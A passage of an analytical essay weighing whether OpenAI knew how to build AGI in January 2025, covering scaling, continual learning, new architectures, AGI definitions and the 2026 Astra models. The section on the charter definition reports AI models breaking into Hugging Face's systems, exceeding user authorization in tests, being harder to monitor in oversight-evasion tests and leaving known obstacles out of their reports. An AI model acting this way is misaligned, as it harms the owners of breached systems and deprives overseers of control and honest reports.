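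In a footnote that Free Press Journal summarizes, Pachocki attributes the steep improvement of 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. He adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. The long-term investment could well include projects that OpenAI had started by January 2025. But starting them doesn't mean OpenAI already had a working method, and outsiders can't tell which ideas it had tested by then and which it discovered later.

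Pachocki also stresses in his post that OpenAI could not have said beforehand which abilities would appear at which scores. He expects more abilities to appear when the score reaches about 0.7, but does not know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, made the stronger claim that "[n]ot one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores.

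This is close to extrapolating from past scaling. OpenAI knew how to lower a model's prediction error and expected improvements to follow, but it had to build each model to find out what they were.

OpenAI's rivals have come just as far. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November 2026 on an index of general ability by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 60. Microsoft says its MAI-2 Base scores 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, though Microsoft has had rights to some of OpenAI's research.

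The rivals' success makes it more likely that the general approach was sound, but less likely that OpenAI had special knowledge in January 2025. If Anthropic and Google could do as well by late 2026 without claiming to know how to build AGI, much of what Altman was confident about may have been common knowledge at the leading laboratories. The companies keep their methods secret, so they may also have reached similar scores in rather different ways.

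### How Altman remembers the plan

Altman gave his history of the plan in July 2026 on the podcast *Invest Like The Best*. 龙 published a Chinese transcript in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*. Altman says OpenAI became convinced with GPT-4, which was clever enough that the company knew it could work out how to add reasoning. OpenAI then believed that reasoning models would lead to what people now call agents, and that agents could do a great deal of valuable work.

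The plan is sensible, and events followed it in order. If OpenAI had this plan in 2023, Altman's claim rested on nearly two years of seeing his forecasts come true. But he described the plan after it had worked, and people remember the ideas that succeeded more easily than the ones they dropped. Noam Brown recalled much more internal argument about what should come after pretraining than Altman described.

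Altman also says in the podcast that OpenAI's main worry in early 2025 was whether demand would grow fast enough to pay for all the computing power it was buying. It branched out into consumer apps and media as a hedge, since these might use the chips if revenue fell short. Altman was publicly confident about AGI in the same months. His confidence in the science was consistent with doubts about the market, but a company certain that it would soon have AI workers to rent out for most jobs would have had less reason to worry about finding customers.

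OpenAI's short-term forecasts have been good. On 1 April 2026 Greg Brockman told Big Technology that the company had "line of sight to much better models coming this year", and Astra arrived five months later. He may already have seen early results, in which case he was partly reporting on work in progress. It is also much easier to predict progress over a few months than all the way to AGI.

### Continual learning

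Shortly before GPT-5's release in August 2025, Altman told reporters that the model was generally intelligent but still lacked something important for AGI as most people define it. He said it did not keep learning from new things it came across while people were using it.

He said much the same eleven months later, in the July 2026 podcast. He found it hard to name things that GPT-5.6 can't do, but said it falls short of AGI because it can't learn continuously in real time or carry out complicated physical tasks by itself. He still thought AGI was very close, and said OpenAI's staff would certainly have called today's models AGI if they had seen them in 2019.

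By his own standard, AGI needed an ability for which OpenAI had released no solution 18 months after the claim. This is the best evidence against the reading that OpenAI had a complete method in January 2025. OpenAI could have known how to build AGI while lacking the resources to do it, but not without knowing how to produce a required ability.

The evidence is weaker against a more modest reading. The charter does not mention continual learning, and a system might outperform people at most work without it, for instance by keeping good notes. Brockman was relying on that possibility when he said that where a model stores its memories is a detail. OpenAI may also have had a promising method that it had not yet put into a product. But then Altman's two remarks would be odd, because he presented the gap as separating OpenAI from AGI and did not say the company had closed it internally.

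### A new architecture

In early 2026 Altman made two statements about breakthroughs, about a month apart. The first was in a Forbes profile. He said that OpenAI had basically built AGI, or come very close to it, then explained that he meant this in a spiritual sense, not a literal one. He said that getting to AGI would still take many medium-sized breakthroughs, but he didn't think it would take a big one. Forbes was skeptical of his larger vision of the future, writing that "it's not clear he quite knows how to get there".

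So he was still expecting new ideas, as he had in 2024 before the airfoil demonstration made them seem less important to him.

The second statement came in a talk in March, when Altman said, "I bet there is another new architecture to find", and that it would improve on transformers as much as transformers had improved on LSTMs. An architecture is the basic design of a neural network. LSTMs, the standard design for language before 2017, read a passage one piece at a time. A transformer can process all the pieces at once during training, so a company can spread the work over thousands of chips. Altman said he would look for such a "mega breakthrough" with the help of AI.

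In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus called this "a significant retrenchment" from what Altman had said 14 months earlier. Altman had mocked Marcus for arguing in 2022 that scaling would not be enough and that the field needed new architectures. Marcus wrote that Altman was now making the same argument, without claiming to have found the new design.

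To show how far Altman had moved, Marcus quoted the earlier claim as "We now know how to build AGI as it's usually understood." Altman actually wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". Marcus's version leaves out "confident" and replaces OpenAI's own understanding of AGI with the usual one. Both changes make the original claim bolder, which makes Altman's retreat from it look larger.

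The larger problem is the word "need" in Marcus's title. Altman bet that a much better architecture exists, but in the words Marcus quotes, he did not say that AGI is impossible without one. A company can know how to build AGI and still expect someone to find a better way. In February Altman had said that he didn't think a big breakthrough was necessary, so unless he changed his mind within weeks, his March bet doesn't contradict the January claim.

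Marcus could reply that this distinction is too fine when the gain is that large. In 2016 an engineer might have said that she knew how to build something like ChatGPT from LSTMs, given enough chips. She might have been right in principle, but nobody did it, and the transformer made the project affordable. If today's architecture would need an impossible amount of electricity and money to reach AGI, then a better one is necessary in practice. Altman has not published an estimate of how much computing power AGI would take with transformers, so no one can tell whether AGI requires his new architecture or would only be easier to build with it.

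Marcus also counted Ilya Sutskever, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis among those who no longer believed in pure scaling. That is a fair description of the mood in early 2026, but less than six months later OpenAI released Astra, from its largest training run ever. Astra shows that the existing approach had more room to improve than Marcus's post suggested, though it doesn't prove that scaling alone is enough, since OpenAI credits the model to years of research as well as computing power.

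### Did OpenAI reach AGI?

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025, proposed a more careful way to measure progress toward AGI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with more than 30 co-authors, including Marcus. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, they borrow from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, psychologists' most widely accepted account of how human mental abilities fit together. They score models out of 10 on each of ten broad abilities, such as mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory and vision, using tasks similar to those psychologists give people.

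GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. The total hides an uneven profile:

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |

Seven months after Altman's claim, the method he was relying on had worked very well on some of the ten abilities. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics and made its largest gain in reasoning, which OpenAI had trained for directly. But it had made no progress in storing new memories, the ability closest to continual learning.

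The scores don't mean that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI. The last few points may be much harder to gain than the first 50, and an employee who forgot everything overnight would struggle in most jobs, however good she was at mathematics. The equal weights are also a choice, and another group might give more weight to memory and less to hearing. The scores measure mental abilities, whereas the charter defines AGI by the work it can do, so a system could score 70 and do most office jobs well, or score 90 and be too unreliable to employ.

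OpenAI's leaders began to speak of AGI as present or imminent in the second half of 2026. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) reports that Altman, in a TIME interview published in late August, forecast that OpenAI would have, though not necessarily sell, a system he would consider AGI before the end of the year. Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, thought the company had covered about 80% of the distance. Infobae notes that this figure is an internal estimate rather than an exact measurement.

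Altman connected the forecast with Astra, which he hoped would be the first OpenAI model to invent new things in a way that mattered. He considers that ability close to the core of AGI. TIME watched a demonstration in which 16 agents divided up a research-level mathematics problem, worked on separate parts and assembled a possible proof.

About a week later OpenAI released Astra, and Brockman ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. "I think it might be about this model," he said. OpenAI's position was that Astra probably marks the start of AGI (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Jensen Huang also called the model AGI, but he runs Nvidia, which sells OpenAI its chips, so he had nothing to lose by endorsing it.

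ARC Prize, whose test produced one of the most impressive results, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. That fits François Chollet's standard, since solving one test does not stop people from devising new tasks that are easy for them and hard for the model. Marcus also disputed the AGI label within days of the launch.

Altman didn't insist on it either. In September, Fortune's interviewer asked him whether he agreed that AGI is AI that outperforms people at most economically viable work, and he said yes. But he thought that asking whether OpenAI had reached it yet could become pedantic and distract people from how capable the models were. That view is reasonable for planning safety measures, because a model that can break into computer systems is dangerous whatever we call it, but it is less convincing from someone whose company says it knows how to reach AGI, because nobody can check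 that claim without deciding whether the company has reached it.

### Astra and the charter definition

The charter requires high autonomy, and OpenAI's own results on this are mixed. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI based a test on that incident to check whether a model facing a very hard task would go beyond what its users had authorized. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and Astra in none. But OpenAI also admitted that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. A model that leaves known obstacles out of its reports needs more supervision, however capable it is, and GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to do this than Astra, according to its safety documentation, which Zvi quotes.

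Reliability is another part of autonomy. On AA-AnalystAgent, a benchmark whose questions require figures from real spreadsheets and reports, OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly five times out of five. If the questions were all equally hard, that would mean about 91% accuracy on each attempt (0.91⁵ ≈ 0.62). A financial analyst who got one figure in eleven wrong would need a colleague to check everything.

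There is much less evidence on whether the model outperforms people at most economically valuable work. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI gave no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of professional tasks. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on a new version of that test, which covers longer projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. But that result compares two models with each other, not with the people who do these jobs. When Epoch AI tried GPT-6.2 Astra on its own staff's work, the model did not meet Epoch's standard for an employee.

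Altman's later remarks also don't claim that AI meets the charter's definition of AGI. At an energy conference in Abu Dhabi, he said that AI had been mostly less smart than the best scientists at the start of 2026 and was now mostly smarter. But he said only that AI "mostly can do a lot of parts of" white-collar jobs, according to Daily Sabah's *AI models smarter than brightest scientists*. That is less than doing the whole job, because the remaining parts may need judgment or a person to take responsibility. He was also talking only about office work, and in July he had named physical tasks as a gap.

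On the evidence so far, Astra and its successor do not meet a strict reading of the charter definition. They may come close to meeting a lenient reading that excludes physical work and allows a good deal of checking. The case that they are AGI is much stronger under the 2023 wording, "generally smarter than humans", and someone who uses that definition could reasonably agree with Brockman.

By early December, no widely reported statement had declared that Altman's forecast for the end of 2026 had come true. If it does, it will happen first inside OpenAI, by a standard that only Altman can apply. On 30 November he and Brockman published the OpenAI essay *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A year before, in OpenAI's anniversary essay, Altman had called superintelligence almost certain within ten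 years. At Amazon's re:Invent conference he said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026).

### What success could prove

Even if OpenAI announces an AGI next year and nearly everyone agrees that it is one, that would not show that the company knew how to build it in January 2025. A hiker who says she knows the way to a village may know the route, or she may plan to walk downhill and ask people, and her arrival would not show which.

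Suppose a company with a sound research plan in January 2025 had an 80% chance of getting as far as OpenAI has, and a company that merely expected scaling to keep working had a 50% chance. These figures are guesses, but the second can't be very low, because several rivals got equally far. Someone who had thought the two descriptions equally likely to fit OpenAI should now put the probability that it had a sound plan at about 62% (80 / 130). The models' success is therefore some evidence of a sound plan, but not strong evidence.

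Specific predictions would be stronger evidence. If OpenAI had predicted in January 2025 that reasoning training would drive its progress that year, that pretraining would recover in 2026 and that models would start to solve open mathematical problems once they reached a certain score, its accuracy would be hard to explain by luck. It published no such predictions, and Pachocki's account suggests that at least the last of these developments surprised the company.

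New ideas along the way don't refute Altman either. OpenAI evidently had some between January 2025 and Astra, and it expects more. The teams that built the first moon rockets understood the physics and could list the remaining problems, so they had good reason to say they knew how to get there, even though they still had a great deal to invent. The test is whether the new ideas solved problems OpenAI already knew about, in ways it thought likely to work, or rescued a failing plan. Cheaper pretraining looks like the former. Continual learning was also a known problem by August 2025 at the latest, but Altman still described it as missing the following summer.
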